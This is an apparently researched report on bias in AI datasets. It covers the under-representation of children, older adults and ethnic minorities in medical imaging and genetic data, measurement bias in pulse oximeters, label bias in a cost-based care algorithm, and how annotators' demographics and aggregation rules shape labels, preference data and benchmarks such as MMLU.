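In the UK, women from Black, Asian and other minority ethnic backgrounds attend mammography, the X-ray test for breast cancer, less often than White women. Kassanje, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Equity, diversity, and inclusion*, report that this gap remains after researchers allow for income and other illnesses. The reasons include language barriers, limited awareness of screening and mistrust of health services. Doctors also tend to find breast cancer later in these women. A dataset built from screening records will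 therefore under-represent them, while one built from cancer clinic records may show their tumours mostly at an advanced stage.

Health datasets can also leave out whole countries. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a review of 110 magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) datasets, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country.

### Children in medical imaging datasets

*Lack of children in public medical imaging data* (Erdman, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 180 public datasets of X-rays, ultrasound and other scans. Six contained only children and 25 contained both children and adults. In the 117 datasets with enough information on age, 4,558 of 489,743 patients (0.9%) were under 18. Cancer datasets explain little of this, since children were still only 1.1% of patients without those datasets.

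The size of the gap depends on the reference population. In an earlier version of the paper, Hua, Heller and colleagues (2025) compared the datasets with the US population, of which children make up 22%. The later version uses children's share of imaging examinations, which was about 4% across seven American health care systems in 2016. This comparison is fairer because healthy children rarely need scans. Even by this measure, children's share of the datasets is less than a quarter of their share of examinations.

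The review covered only data that anyone can download without the owner's approval. This rule excluded most of the children's cancer datasets in one large archive, because access to them is more tightly controlled. Hospitals and companies may hold many more children's scans than the review found. But public data matters because many researchers depend on it. Of 46 papers from a specialist conference in 2023 and 2024, 37 used public datasets and only one was about children.

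The shortage varies greatly by type of scan. The table counts images, not patients, and some of the ratios are estimates because not every dataset included a count of its scans by type.

| Type of scan | Adult images for each child's image | Largest source of children's images |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasound | 6 | EchoNet-Peds, heart scans (100%) |
| X-ray | 47 | RSNA Pediatric Bone Age, hand X-rays (70%) |
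| MRI | 295 | BONBID-HIE, brain scans of newborns (77%) |
| CT (three-dimensional X-ray) | 302 | LoDoPaB-CT (72%) |
| Photographs of the retina | 2,456 | CHASE DB1 (100%) |

All the children's ultrasound images came from a single collection of heart scans. Although ultrasound appears to be the best-covered type of imaging, these images would be no use to a team building a tool to detect appendicitis in children. Most of the children's X-rays show hands, so they are no use for a model that reads chest X-rays.

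Some of the variation reflects good medical practice. Doctors prefer ultrasound for children because it involves no radiation, while older adults have many CT and MRI scans to look for cancer. When children need X-rays, lower doses can reduce image contrast. Erdman and colleagues therefore warn against collecting children's scans in a way that imitates adult practice, since the dataset would not resemble the scans doctors actually take of children.

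Information on age can also disappear when developers combine datasets. Sixteen of the 180 datasets reused data from earlier ones. Eight of these drew on data that included patients' ages, and all eight left the ages out. The developers of MedSAM, a general-purpose model for outlining organs and tumours, combined 26 public datasets into nearly 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines, but the combined dataset had no information on the spread of ages. Erdman and colleagues traced the sources and estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children. Someone with only the combined dataset could not have worked this out or given children's scans more weight in training.

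From 2012 to 2022, BraTS, an annual competition for software that outlines brain tumours, used only adult scans. It added children's scans in 2023.

### Why models find enlarged hearts in healthy children

Doctors often judge heart size on a chest X-ray by dividing the width of the heart by the width of the chest. In adults, a heart with a ratio above about 0.5 usually counts as enlarged. Young children have larger hearts relative to their chests, and a healthy newborn can have a ratio of up to about 0.6. A ratio of 0.55 is therefore normal for a baby but would suggest heart disease in an adult.

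To see whether models make this mistake, Erdman and colleagues trained a classifier on each of four datasets from Vietnam, Spain and the United States to detect enlarged hearts. Most patients were adults, and the few children were mainly older, with almost no infants. The researchers then tested the models on healthy adults and on healthy children aged 0 to 10 from a Vietnamese hospital.

The models wrongly detected an enlarged heart more often in younger children. The correlation between age and the false-positive rate was −0.93, and the pattern appeared regardless of the training dataset. Healthy adults showed no consistent pattern by age. Adjusting the contrast of the children's X-rays to match the adult ones did not solve the problem. Differences between hospitals are an unlikely cause, because all the children came from the same hospital.

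This is strong evidence that adult-trained models misread young children's anatomy. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of error aggregation bias, because the same heart-to-chest ratio means different things at different ages. The correlation measures how steadily false alarms rise as age falls, but not how many healthy babies a hospital would send for unnecessary tests. The experiment included no children with heart disease, so it doesn't show whether the models would detect real cases.

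The error matters because doctors sometimes use tools made for adults on children when they have no alternative. According to Erdman and colleagues, only 17% of the AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are labeled for use in children.

### Older adults in trials and datasets

Older adults have more scans than any other age group, so hospital archives should contain many scans of older adults, but clinical trials often include few people of this age. Kassanje and colleagues cite a review of 53 trials of scans for chest pain, in which people aged 75 and over took part at about a fifth of the rate expected from their share of patients (a participation-to-prevalence ratio of 0.21). People under 65 took part at about twice the expected rate.

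A model trained on such trials would have few examples from the patients whose scans are hardest to read. Frailty and ordinary wear on the body can produce vague findings that resemble disease. A model that learned what is normal from 50-year-olds' scans might flag harmless changes in an 85-year-old, who could then have a risky procedure for no benefit.

There is less evidence on older adults in imaging datasets than on children. Erdman and colleagues compared children with adults as a whole, so their totals don't show how many patients were over 75. In *Strategies to Mitigate Age-Related Bias in Machine Learning*, Chu (2024) searched research up to January 2022 and found only eight studies that had tried to correct bias against older people. One concerned medical scans, six concerned faces and one concerned hands. The datasets in the review included four collections of brain scans, but Chu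 could not readily find their exact age breakdowns.

In one of the face studies, Babak Taati and colleagues photographed 86 people aged 65 or over, 42 of them with dementia, to improve software that could recognise pain in people unable to describe it. After further training on photographs of people with dementia, one program located facial features accurately in 91% of images, up from 87%, while another stayed at around 90%. The gain was modest, but the study shows that researchers can collect data on people with dementia, many of whom Sony's FHIBE dataset excluded for their protection.

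### Missing and skewed records of ethnicity

Health datasets often don't record ethnicity, so nobody can tell how well they cover different ethnic groups. *Gender and racial bias unveiled* (2025) checked 390 studies of clinical AI in many branches of medicine. Two reviews looked at eye care, where AI systems already screen photographs of the retina for disease. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* (2025) examined the datasets researchers used to test commercial products, and *Multi-Year Analysis of Demographic Reporting in Ophthalmology Artificial Intelligence Studies* (2026) examined papers in highly cited journals. The table also includes figures that Erdman and colleagues and *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cite on FDA files.

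| What researchers checked | Reported age | Reported ethnicity or race |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical AI studies worldwide | – | 15% |
| Clinical AI studies from the US | – | 56% |
| 192 datasets for testing commercial eye-care AI | 52% | 21% |
| Eye-care AI papers, 2020–2023 | – | 36% |
| FDA files on AI devices | 18% | 4% |

Some countries restrict the collection of ethnic data or rarely ask for it, which may partly explain why American studies report it more often. Even when researchers collect demographic data, they don't always publish it. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a comparison of glaucoma detection models, used four public datasets, none of which came with usable demographic data. An Indian hospital had collected one of them from patients aged 40 to 80, with roughly equal numbers of men and women, according to its original paper. But the public files don't give each patient's age or sex,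 so nobody can use them to compare error rates between these groups.

Hospital records also have gaps. Moorfields Eye Hospital in London serves a very diverse population, but in a study of 12,230 pairs of retinal photographs, *Macula- Versus Disc-Centered Fundus Photography* (2026), ethnicity was missing for 20.2% of the pairs. Such gaps may not be random, since records of underserved groups are more likely to be incomplete or wrong (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, 2024). Developers who drop every patient of unknown ethnicity may therefore remove more people from the groups they most need to study.

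Coverage is often badly skewed where researchers can measure it. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) combined public datasets into a collection of more than 1.1 million images of skin conditions. Only 5.8% showed the two darkest skin types on the Fitzpatrick scale, and 3.0% showed children. The number of images has grown exponentially, but recent additions have brought less new information because many show common growths on fair skin.

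The 5.8% figure is higher than in an earlier review of skin cancer images, where 11 of 2,436 images, or 0.5%, showed one of the two darkest skin types. This doesn't prove that coverage has improved, since the earlier review looked only at skin cancer, which is more common in people with light skin. According to *Artificial Intelligence and New Technologies in Melanoma Diagnosis* (2025), several datasets from before 2020 also remained the main benchmarks in nearly all dermatology AI studies from 2020 to 2025.

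Including images of darker skin in training data is not enough if studies don't report results separately by skin type. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (2026) describes a review that found 22 studies with at least 10% of their training images from people with darker skin, but none of the 22 reported accuracy by skin type.

Genetic data is even less balanced. Researchers find genes linked to disease through genome-wide association studies, which compare the DNA of many people with and without a condition. By mid-2025, people of European ancestry made up 90.53% of all participants in these studies, according to *Ancestry gaps in cardiovascular GWAS* (2026), although they are less than a fifth of the world's population. A model that predicts disease from DNA may therefore miss variants that are common only in other groups.

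Underrepresenting some ethnic groups in health datasets can also hold back treatment for everyone. *A comprehensive overview of the biological foundations of ADHD* (2026) gives the example of mutations in the PCSK9 gene that lower cholesterol and protect against heart disease. They had a combined frequency of 2% in African Americans and less than 0.1% in European Americans. A study of 1,000 people from each group would include about 20 African American carriers and at most one European American carrier. The discovery led to a new class of cholesterol drugs, which doctors now prescribe to patients of any ancestry.

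### Pulse oximeters and darker skin

A dataset can include enough people from every group and still contain worse measurements for some of them. The best-known example is readings from the pulse oximeter, a clip that estimates blood oxygen by shining red and infrared light through a finger. How much of each light the blood absorbs depends on how much oxygen it carries, and the device converts the ratio into a percentage. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin darker, can make this percentage too high.

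Researchers have reported links between skin tone and oximeter errors for about four decades, but the problem drew wide attention only in 2020. That year, Michael Sjoding and colleagues compared oximeter readings with arterial blood tests in American hospitals. They looked for patients whose oximeter showed 92% to 96% when their true oxygen level was below 88%, which is dangerously low. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, gives the rates as 11.7% for Black patients and 3.6% for White patients.

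That study used race as a stand-in for skin tone. Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026), in *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, measured skin tone directly with an optical instrument. They tested five fingertip oximeters on 903 patients in 24 English intensive care units and compared 11,018 readings with blood tests. England's National Health Service had given these models to people with covid-19 to use at home. It advised them to seek medical help at a reading of 94% or lower and to go to an emergency department at 92% or lower.

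At the same true oxygen level, readings averaged 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for patients with dark skin than for those with light skin, depending on the device model. This small difference had a large effect near the cutoff for calling for help. When the true level was 92% or lower, 1.2% to 26.9% of readings for light skin were above 94%, and so would not have prompted a call, compared with 7.6% to 62.2% for dark skin.

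A calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose an oximeter's readings for patients with a true oxygen saturation of 92% follow a bell curve with a mean of 92.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. About 16% of the readings will be above 94%. If darker skin raises the mean by 1.5 points, to 94%, half of the readings will be above 94%.

All five oximeter models read too low when oxygen levels were high, so the upward shift seen with darker skin could bring a reading closer to the true value. Patients with darker skin also had fewer false alarms. As a result, the standard measure of overall accuracy showed no clear pattern by skin tone. The international standard for oximeters relies on that measure, requires data from only 10 people and sets no rule on their skin tone.

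The study's patients were critically ill, and poor circulation can worsen the effect of skin tone, so the gap may be smaller among people using these devices at home. The results also don't apply directly to the more expensive oximeters that hospitals use.

A mistaken reading in a dataset looks like any other number. A model trained on hospital records to predict which patients will deteriorate could therefore treat a dark-skinned patient's oxygen saturation reading of 95% as a sign of low risk, even if the true level is lower. Adding more records from dark-skinned patients would not correct this, because those records would contain the same error.

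Regulators have been slow to fix this. In 2013 the FDA recommended that manufacturers test oximeters on people with a range of skin tones, but did not require it. Sleep Review, a trade magazine, reports that only 25% of the FDA's clearance summaries since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. Some manufacturers may have done tests that the summaries don't mention.

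The FDA's draft *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), which had not taken effect by April 2026, proposed stricter testing. Manufacturers would measure skin tone with an instrument as well as by eye, and test each device on at least 150 people. However, Martin and colleagues point out that the draft would accept a difference of 1.5 percentage points between light and dark skin. That is as large as the biggest difference they found, which was enough to cause many missed cases.

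New hardware might reduce the error. Benner, Goel and Rea (2026), in *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, link the bias to light sources that emit a mixture of wavelengths. They calculate that single-wavelength sources could minimise it, but this result comes from a mathematical model based on published data. Even if such devices work, they won't correct readings already in hospital databases.

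The way doctors interpret a measurement can also introduce bias. Spirometry, a test of how much air a person can breathe out, compares each patient with a reference value. For a long time these values were adjusted on the assumption that Black and Asian people naturally have smaller lungs, an idea that Kassanje and colleagues trace to the era of slavery. A Black patient with damaged lungs could therefore get a normal result. When researchers removed the adjustment, many Black patients moved into a more severe category of lung disease. Doctors use spirometry to decide who needs a chest scan, so the adjustment may also have kept some of these patients out of imaging datasets. In 2023 the American Thoracic Society recommended reference values that don't depend on race, but older records still contain results based on the adjusted values.

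### When cost stood in for need

A 2019 paper by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues became the standard example of label bias in health care. They studied an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering extra help with complex illnesses. The developers wanted to find the patients who most needed care, but need is hard to measure, so they trained the algorithm to predict each patient's future health care costs instead.

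Sicker people tend to cost more, but the American health system has spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. For example, one of two women with the same diabetes and heart disease might see specialists regularly and cost $12,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $8,000. Both figures are correct, but a model that uses cost to measure need will rank the second woman as healthier.

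Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the manufacturer on a version that predicted a combination of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

Chu mentions the case alongside the under-representation of Black patients in health data. But adding records of more Black patients would not have fixed the problem, because they would have shown the same low costs, so the developers had to change what the algorithm predicted. Even a better label may still be biased, because a count of diagnosed illnesses also depends on how often someone sees a doctor.

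The study influenced later policy, including a 2024 US rule that requires health care organisations receiving federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce discrimination from tools that support decisions about patients. A hospital can't reliably identify discrimination by checking only how well a tool predicts its label, because the 2019 algorithm was biased even though it predicted its label, cost, well for both Black and White patients.

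### The STANDING Together recommendations

STANDING Together, an international project, drew up recommendations for people who make or use health datasets. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed, including patients, doctors, computer scientists and regulators. In the main consultation, 194 participants from 25 countries voted on draft items over several rounds. Alderman and colleagues published the final set of 29 recommendations in December 2024. Eighteen cover how to document a dataset, and the other 11 how to use one.

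The documentation recommendations address each of the problems described above. Dataset makers should:

- list the groups in the data and any that are missing, with the reasons
- explain who recorded each person's ethnicity and other attributes, preferably the person concerned, and whether anyone later merged categories
- give the proportion of answers marked "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say"
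- report whether some groups have more missing data than others
- describe any instruments that may be less accurate for some groups, such as pulse oximeters

Publishing these details can put people at risk. A rare combination of age, ethnicity and illness may identify a patient, and in some countries information about sexual orientation could lead to imprisonment. In such cases, the recommendations are to publish totals instead of individual records. This protects patients but makes it harder to compare a model's errors between groups.

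The recommendations are voluntary, and the evidence so far suggests that few datasets come with this kind of documentation. Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, divided the 18 documentation items into 51 pieces of information and compared them with five standard forms for describing datasets. Healthsheet, a questionnaire that Google researchers designed for health data, covers the most, with 29 of the 51. Thirteen, including how labelling might have introduced bias, were missing from all five forms.

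The researchers then searched for completed forms and found 260. Only 18 described health datasets, and just two were Healthsheets. This is indirect evidence, since a team could follow STANDING Together in an ordinary journal article without using any of these forms, and many health datasets are older than the recommendations. But the Healthsheet had been available since 2022, so publishing a suitable form was not enough to get many people to use it. Heinke and colleagues recommend a single standard form for health data, with software that fills in part of it.

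## Who labels the data, and whose judgments become the labels

Many labels are opinions, such as whether a comment is offensive or which of two chatbot answers is better, and they depend on whom the developers ask. The toxicity filters that remove web pages were trained on such judgments. Other labels, such as the cost of a patient's medical care, can mislead even though no one has judged the patient.

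### How several answers become one label

A team that needs labels first recruits annotators, who may be paid workers on a crowdsourcing site, students, specialists or the researchers themselves. It then writes guidelines. Annotators apply a fixed definition under prescriptive guidelines, even if they disagree with it, and give their own opinions under descriptive ones. Several annotators usually judge each item, and the team combines their answers.

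Under prescriptive guidelines, labels mostly reflect the views of whoever wrote the definition, and definitions change. *Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025), a survey of 135 hate speech datasets in 36 languages, gives the example of Meta and X, which have both changed their policies on transphobic speech. The same post could therefore get different labels in different years.

The rule for combining annotators' answers also affects the label. Suppose a 70-year-old man complains online about pension cuts and someone replies, "Time for your nap, grandad." If two annotators in their sixties find the reply offensive and three in their twenties don't, a majority vote labels it not offensive.

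| Rule | What the dataset records |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not offensive |
| Offensive if at least two annotators say so | Offensive |
| Discard items on which annotators disagree | Nothing |
| Keep the share of votes (a "soft label") | 40% offensive |

A majority vote gives the reply the same label as a comment that no annotator objected to. A model trained on that label learns to classify such remarks as harmless, and a benchmark that uses it counts a model's answer as wrong if it matches the two older annotators' judgment. In the hate speech survey, 48 of the 135 datasets used a simple majority, 27 used extra annotators to settle disagreements, and nine excluded the disputed items.

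Majority voting is popular because it removes random mistakes, which are common. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time. If each of five annotators independently makes a mistake 20% of the time, the chance that at least three are wrong is only about 6%:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

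The same calculation shows how the vote can discard a minority's reading. Suppose everyone over 60 finds the reply offensive, nobody younger does, and people over 60 are a fifth of the annotators. If the team picks five annotators at random, those over 60 will be a majority only 6% of the time. About 61% of the time, one or two of them will object and be outvoted. In the remaining 33% of cases, the panel will have nobody over 60, so the vote will be unanimous. The label will therefore be "not offensive" about 94% of the time, even if the pool of annotators has the right share of older people.

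### What researchers report about annotators

Users of a dataset need to know who annotated it to judge whose opinions it contains. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) checked how often papers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that deals with human language, report this. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. On a test set of 72 tasks, the model matched the agreed human answers about as often (79.9%) as two people matched each other (79.2%).

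Papers usually report where the annotators came from, such as a crowdsourcing site or a university (90.4% of tasks), and how many items they labelled (86.0%), but much less about the annotators themselves.

| Detail reported | Tasks, 2018–2021 | Tasks, 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |
| Training | 12.9% | 21.0% |
| Language proficiency | 17.6% | 26.2% |
| Country of residence | 11.9% | 14.7% |
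| Gender | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| Age | 0.8% | 7.3% |
| National origin | 0.5% | 2.9% |

Over the whole period, papers gave annotators' ages for about 5% of tasks and their national origin for about 2%. The audit had no category for ethnicity. The true rates may be lower, because the researchers searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned human annotation, and such papers probably describe it more fully. Not every omission matters, since an annotator's age, for example, is unlikely to affect whether they can find the verbs in a sentence.

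Annotators' backgrounds are more likely to matter for hate speech, where reporting on them is better but still patchy. Of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate*, 78 had no annotator demographics. Age was available for 33, and location, such as nationality, for 18.

Good documentation can reveal how narrow a group of annotators was. Kunilovskaya and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haber and colleagues as an example of thorough reporting. In that study, 14 annotators, mostly Indonesian, labeled 15,000 comments for online attacks. All were between 18 and 39, and only one identified as Javanese, although Javanese people make up about 40% of Indonesia's population.

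Annotators may also come from a different culture than the writers, and even someone who reads English well can miss an insult that depends on local slang. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues, 2025) examined a dataset of English and Spanish tweets that annotators had labelled as sexist or not. About 64% of the people labelling Spanish tweets were from Spanish-speaking countries, but only 24% of those labelling English tweets were from English-speaking countries.

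### The dispute over annotators' backgrounds

Researchers disagree about how much differences between annotators affect labels. In 2019, Maarten Sap and colleagues found that tweets in African American English were labelled offensive more often than other tweets in several widely used hate speech datasets. Models trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans as offensive. Annotators were less likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive when the researchers pointed out the writer's probable dialect or race, which suggests that some of them had misread ordinary speech as abuse.

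A year earlier, Mark Díaz and colleagues had tested 15 tools that rate text as positive or negative. Sentences with words for "young" were 66% more likely to get a positive score than the same sentences with words for "old". This experiment measured the tools' scores, so it doesn't show whether the bias came from annotators or from the text they labelled.

Later studies compare annotators directly. In the sexism data, the odds of a Latino annotator calling a tweet sexist (the chance of a "yes" divided by the chance of a "no") were 0.46 times those of a White annotator. People living in Africa had 0.06 times the odds of those living in Europe. Black annotators had 5.5 times the odds of White annotators, but that figure is misleading on its own, because the two estimates combine to give a Black annotator living in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White annotator living in Europe. The study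 found no significant effect of age, although it grouped everyone aged 46 and over together.

Age mattered more in some other datasets. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, compared demographic predictors of ratings in five datasets. Age was the strongest predictor in the three that covered offensive comments, toxic comments and conversations between doctors and patients, and race was the strongest in the other two. But even the strongest predictor can be weak. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, linked sharply divided ratings to ethnicity in three of four datasets and to age in only one.

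However, there is evidence that knowing an annotator's background barely helps to predict their answers. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed three datasets with several annotators per item. No single demographic attribute explained more than 6.2% of the variation in answers to the same item. Two annotators from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

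Mohammadi and colleagues also conclude that background matters little, attributing 92% of the variance in the sexism labels to the tweets and 8% to demographic factors. Their own figures don't support this split. The statistical model gave a variance of 33.72 for differences between tweets, 5.54 for differences between individual annotators and 0.30 for language. For yes-or-no answers, the usual formula adds a fixed 3.29 for random variation:

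(33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30) ÷ (33.72 + 5.54 + 0.30 + 3.29) = 92.3%

The 92% therefore includes about 79% from the tweets and about 13% from individual annotators, even after the model allows for their demographics. The remaining 8% is the fixed random term, which doesn't measure the effect of demographics. The content of the tweet matters most, and people with similar backgrounds often disagree.

Part of the dispute comes from how researchers treat repeated answers from the same person. POPQUORN, a dataset of offensiveness ratings, has about 13,000 ratings from only 262 people. Researchers who treat every rating as independent can mistake the habits of a few strict older annotators for an effect of age. When Mohammadi and colleagues treated ratings as independent, all nine demographic effects they estimated were highly significant. After they accounted for individual tweets and annotators, three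 were significant at the 5% level.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa made similar allowances when they analysed four datasets in *Who and What?* (2026). They found no clear effect of age or any other personal attribute on its own in POPQUORN, where Xu and colleagues had identified age as the strongest predictor. But the number of hateful words in a comment affected older annotators' ratings more than younger ones'. In a separate hate speech dataset, older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives but higher ratings among liberals, so averaging across political views would hide both differences.

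### How a small effect can change a label

Both sides can be right, because an attribute that explains little of the variation in answers can still change the result of a close vote. Suppose 37.5% of one group and 62.5% of another, equally large group find a comment offensive. Group membership then explains only 6.25% of the variance in answers (0.125² ÷ 0.25), close to the highest share that Wang, Zhang and colleagues found. Guessing each person's answer from their group would be right 62.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. But if a team drew all five annotators from the first group, the majority would call the comment offensive 28% of the time, compared with 72% if all five came from the second group.

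The same difference in odds between groups also has a larger effect on contested items than on clear ones. By one estimate, the odds that a Latino annotator will call a tweet sexist are 0.46 times those of a White annotator with otherwise similar characteristics. If the White annotator has a 99% chance of saying yes, the Latino annotator has a 98% chance. If the White annotator's chance is 50%, the Latino annotator's is 32%. A dataset made up mostly of clear cases will therefore show a small average effect, even if the difference between groups often determines the labels of borderline cases.

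Opposite effects can also cancel out. If one joke offends mainly women and another mainly men, the two groups may give the same average rating across both jokes. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos therefore advise against pooling answers to different comments before looking for divisions.

Most datasets have too few answers per item to find these divisions. One dataset of toxic comments had 17,280 annotators but only about five answers per comment, perhaps three from women and two from men. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos estimate that 20 annotators per item are enough for a reasonably reliable analysis, but only one family of datasets had enough answers to test this properly.

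Collecting 20 answers for every item would be expensive, but a team could collect extra answers only for disputed items. For 10,000 comments, 20 answers each would total 200,000, while five answers each, plus 15 more for the most disputed tenth, would total 65,000. This approach would miss comments that looked unanimous only because nobody from the affected group was on the panel. Maurer and colleagues suggest choosing annotators to suit the content, for example by asking many women from different backgrounds to judge slurs aimed at women.

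Teams can also publish every annotator's answer, so that users can choose how to combine them. Few do anything like this. In the audit by Kunilovskaya and colleagues, only 14 of the 2,667 tasks kept disagreement as soft labels. As with patients' records, details such as age and ethnicity could identify individual annotators, so some datasets may need restricted access.

### Who supplies preference data

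The people who compare chatbot answers influence how a model behaves towards all its users. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI described in 2022, about 40 contractors did this work, under instructions that limited how far they could apply their own values. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. Nearly three-quarters were under 35, and none was 65 or over. Older people can thus be absent even when contractors from poorer countries are well represented.

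Developers typically use these comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each answer a score *r*. In the standard version, the predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

If 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A about 0.41 higher, the natural logarithm of 0.6 ÷ 0.4. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for everyone, including the 40% who preferred B. If most of that 40% live in one country or belong to one age group, the result is much like a majority vote.

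Most early preference datasets recorded little about the people who supplied the ratings. In 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released PRISM, which linked ratings to profiles of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants held about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers. People aged 55 and over were more likely to discuss elections and travel, while those aged 18 to 24 more often asked about relationships and finding a job. People in almost every other region asked about abortion less often than Americans did. The models' ranking also depended on which region's ratings the researchers used.

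PRISM is good evidence that the choice of participants affects which model ranks highest. It is weaker evidence that people of different ages or from different countries want different answers to the same question, because participants chose their own topics. A model might rank higher in one region because people there asked questions it handled well. Nearly all the conversations were in English, which excluded many people in the countries where the participants were born.

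For Community Alignment, a larger collection from 2025, people in different countries made the same kinds of choices in their own languages. Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues first surveyed 15,000 people in representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The respondents' preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. The team then collected almost 200,000 comparisons from annotators in the five countries.

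They also found that recruiting more varied annotators isn't enough. Developers often ask annotators to choose among several answers from one model, and these answers tend to express similar values. If someone asks whether to move away from ageing parents for a job and every answer stresses personal ambition, an annotator who puts family duty first can't express that preference. The researchers therefore prompted the model to write deliberately different answers, which helped later training capture varied preferences. However, Community Alignment covers only five countries, none of them in Africa.

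### When models replace annotators

Developers increasingly use language models as annotators because they are cheaper and faster than people. Since 2022, some developers have also had models choose between chatbot answers according to written principles. The people who write those principles have much the same influence as people who write annotation guidelines.

In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models used as annotators favour some groups' opinions. Three models, all since superseded, labelled texts from four datasets for toxicity, offensiveness or politeness. The models agreed more often with White annotators in two of the datasets but with non-White annotators in another. Their estimated chance of agreeing with any group stayed between 46% and 55%. Disagreement among the human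 annotators predicted the models' agreement with them far better than the annotators' gender, race or education did.

Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representing particular groups' views is not a substantial concern when models label data. Their results suggest that these models did not consistently favour any of the groups tested, but the conclusion is too broad because the study did not test age or country, and it combined Black, Asian and other annotators into a single "non-White" group. Opposite errors may also have cancelled out if a model's labels differed from White annotators' labels on some comments and from non-White annotators' labels on others.

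Asking a model for several answers doesn't provide several people's views. Mohammadi and colleagues had models label each tweet six times and took the majority answer. They also gave the models personas, such as a Black woman aged 23 to 45 living in Africa. Personas reduced the accuracy of GPT-4o mini from 79% to 78% in English and from 81% to 80% in Spanish. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy on Spanish tweets fell from 64% to 58%. Combining the answers into one label makes this a poor test of whether a persona can represent a minority view, because that view would be outvoted again.

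Models can do better when predicting a group's average opinion. Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked models to reason about how a text might affect a person with a particular background. Accuracy on individual answers was almost unchanged, at 58.8% compared with 58.7% without demographic information. But the mean squared error in predicting the average opinion of all annotators fell by about a third, from 0.191 to 0.128. Personal differences largely even out in an average, which makes a modest improvement easier to see.

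Xu and colleagues proposed using model-generated answers where a dataset has few annotators from a group, and found that these answers matched human ones moderately well. But the fewer human answers a dataset has from a group, the harder it is for developers to check the model's answers for that group. A model imitating a 75-year-old may rely on the same stereotypes of gentle, dependent old people that appear in generated stories. Before using its answers, developers would need to compare them with answers from enough real 75-year-olds, so they would still have to recruit some annotators of that age.

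## Which cultures and age groups the test sets cover

People also decide which answers count as correct in a benchmark. Models don't normally learn from benchmarks, so a biased benchmark does harm indirectly, through developers who can't see the failures it doesn't test for and who tend to keep whatever changes raise the score. Suppose a team can add either American textbooks or Swahili newspapers to its training data, but not both. If its benchmark includes questions about American history but none about East Africa, the textbooks will look like the better choice, even for a product the team plans to sell in Kenya.

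### The culture in a general-knowledge test

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), published in 2020, became a standard test of what language models know. It has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, all from English-language sources. For *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had 200 annotators review 50 questions from each subject. A question counted as culturally sensitive if at least half of its annotators said it required knowledge of a particular culture, region or English dialect.

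Of the 2,850 questions reviewed, 792 (28%) were culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of the culture tags, South Asian culture for 4% and African cultures for 1.1%. North America and Europe together accounted for 84.9% of the region tags. Nearly three-quarters of the questions on Western culture were about the United States.

The paper's introduction gives the share of questions that need Western knowledge as 28%, but that figure includes questions that need knowledge of any culture or region. Based on the paper's more detailed numbers, about 11% of the sample needed knowledge of Western culture and about 16% needed knowledge of North America or Europe, with some overlap. The shares in the full test may be higher, because the subjects differ in size. Moral Scenarios, whose questions are about "moral standards in the US", makes up 895 of the full test's questions, and the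 annotators flagged every one they saw.

Singh and colleagues then ranked 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the whole sample and on each part of it. Compared with the whole-sample ranking, an average of 3.4 ranks per language changed on the culture-neutral questions and 5.7 on the culturally sensitive ones. The questions in a benchmark could therefore affect which model a developer chooses.

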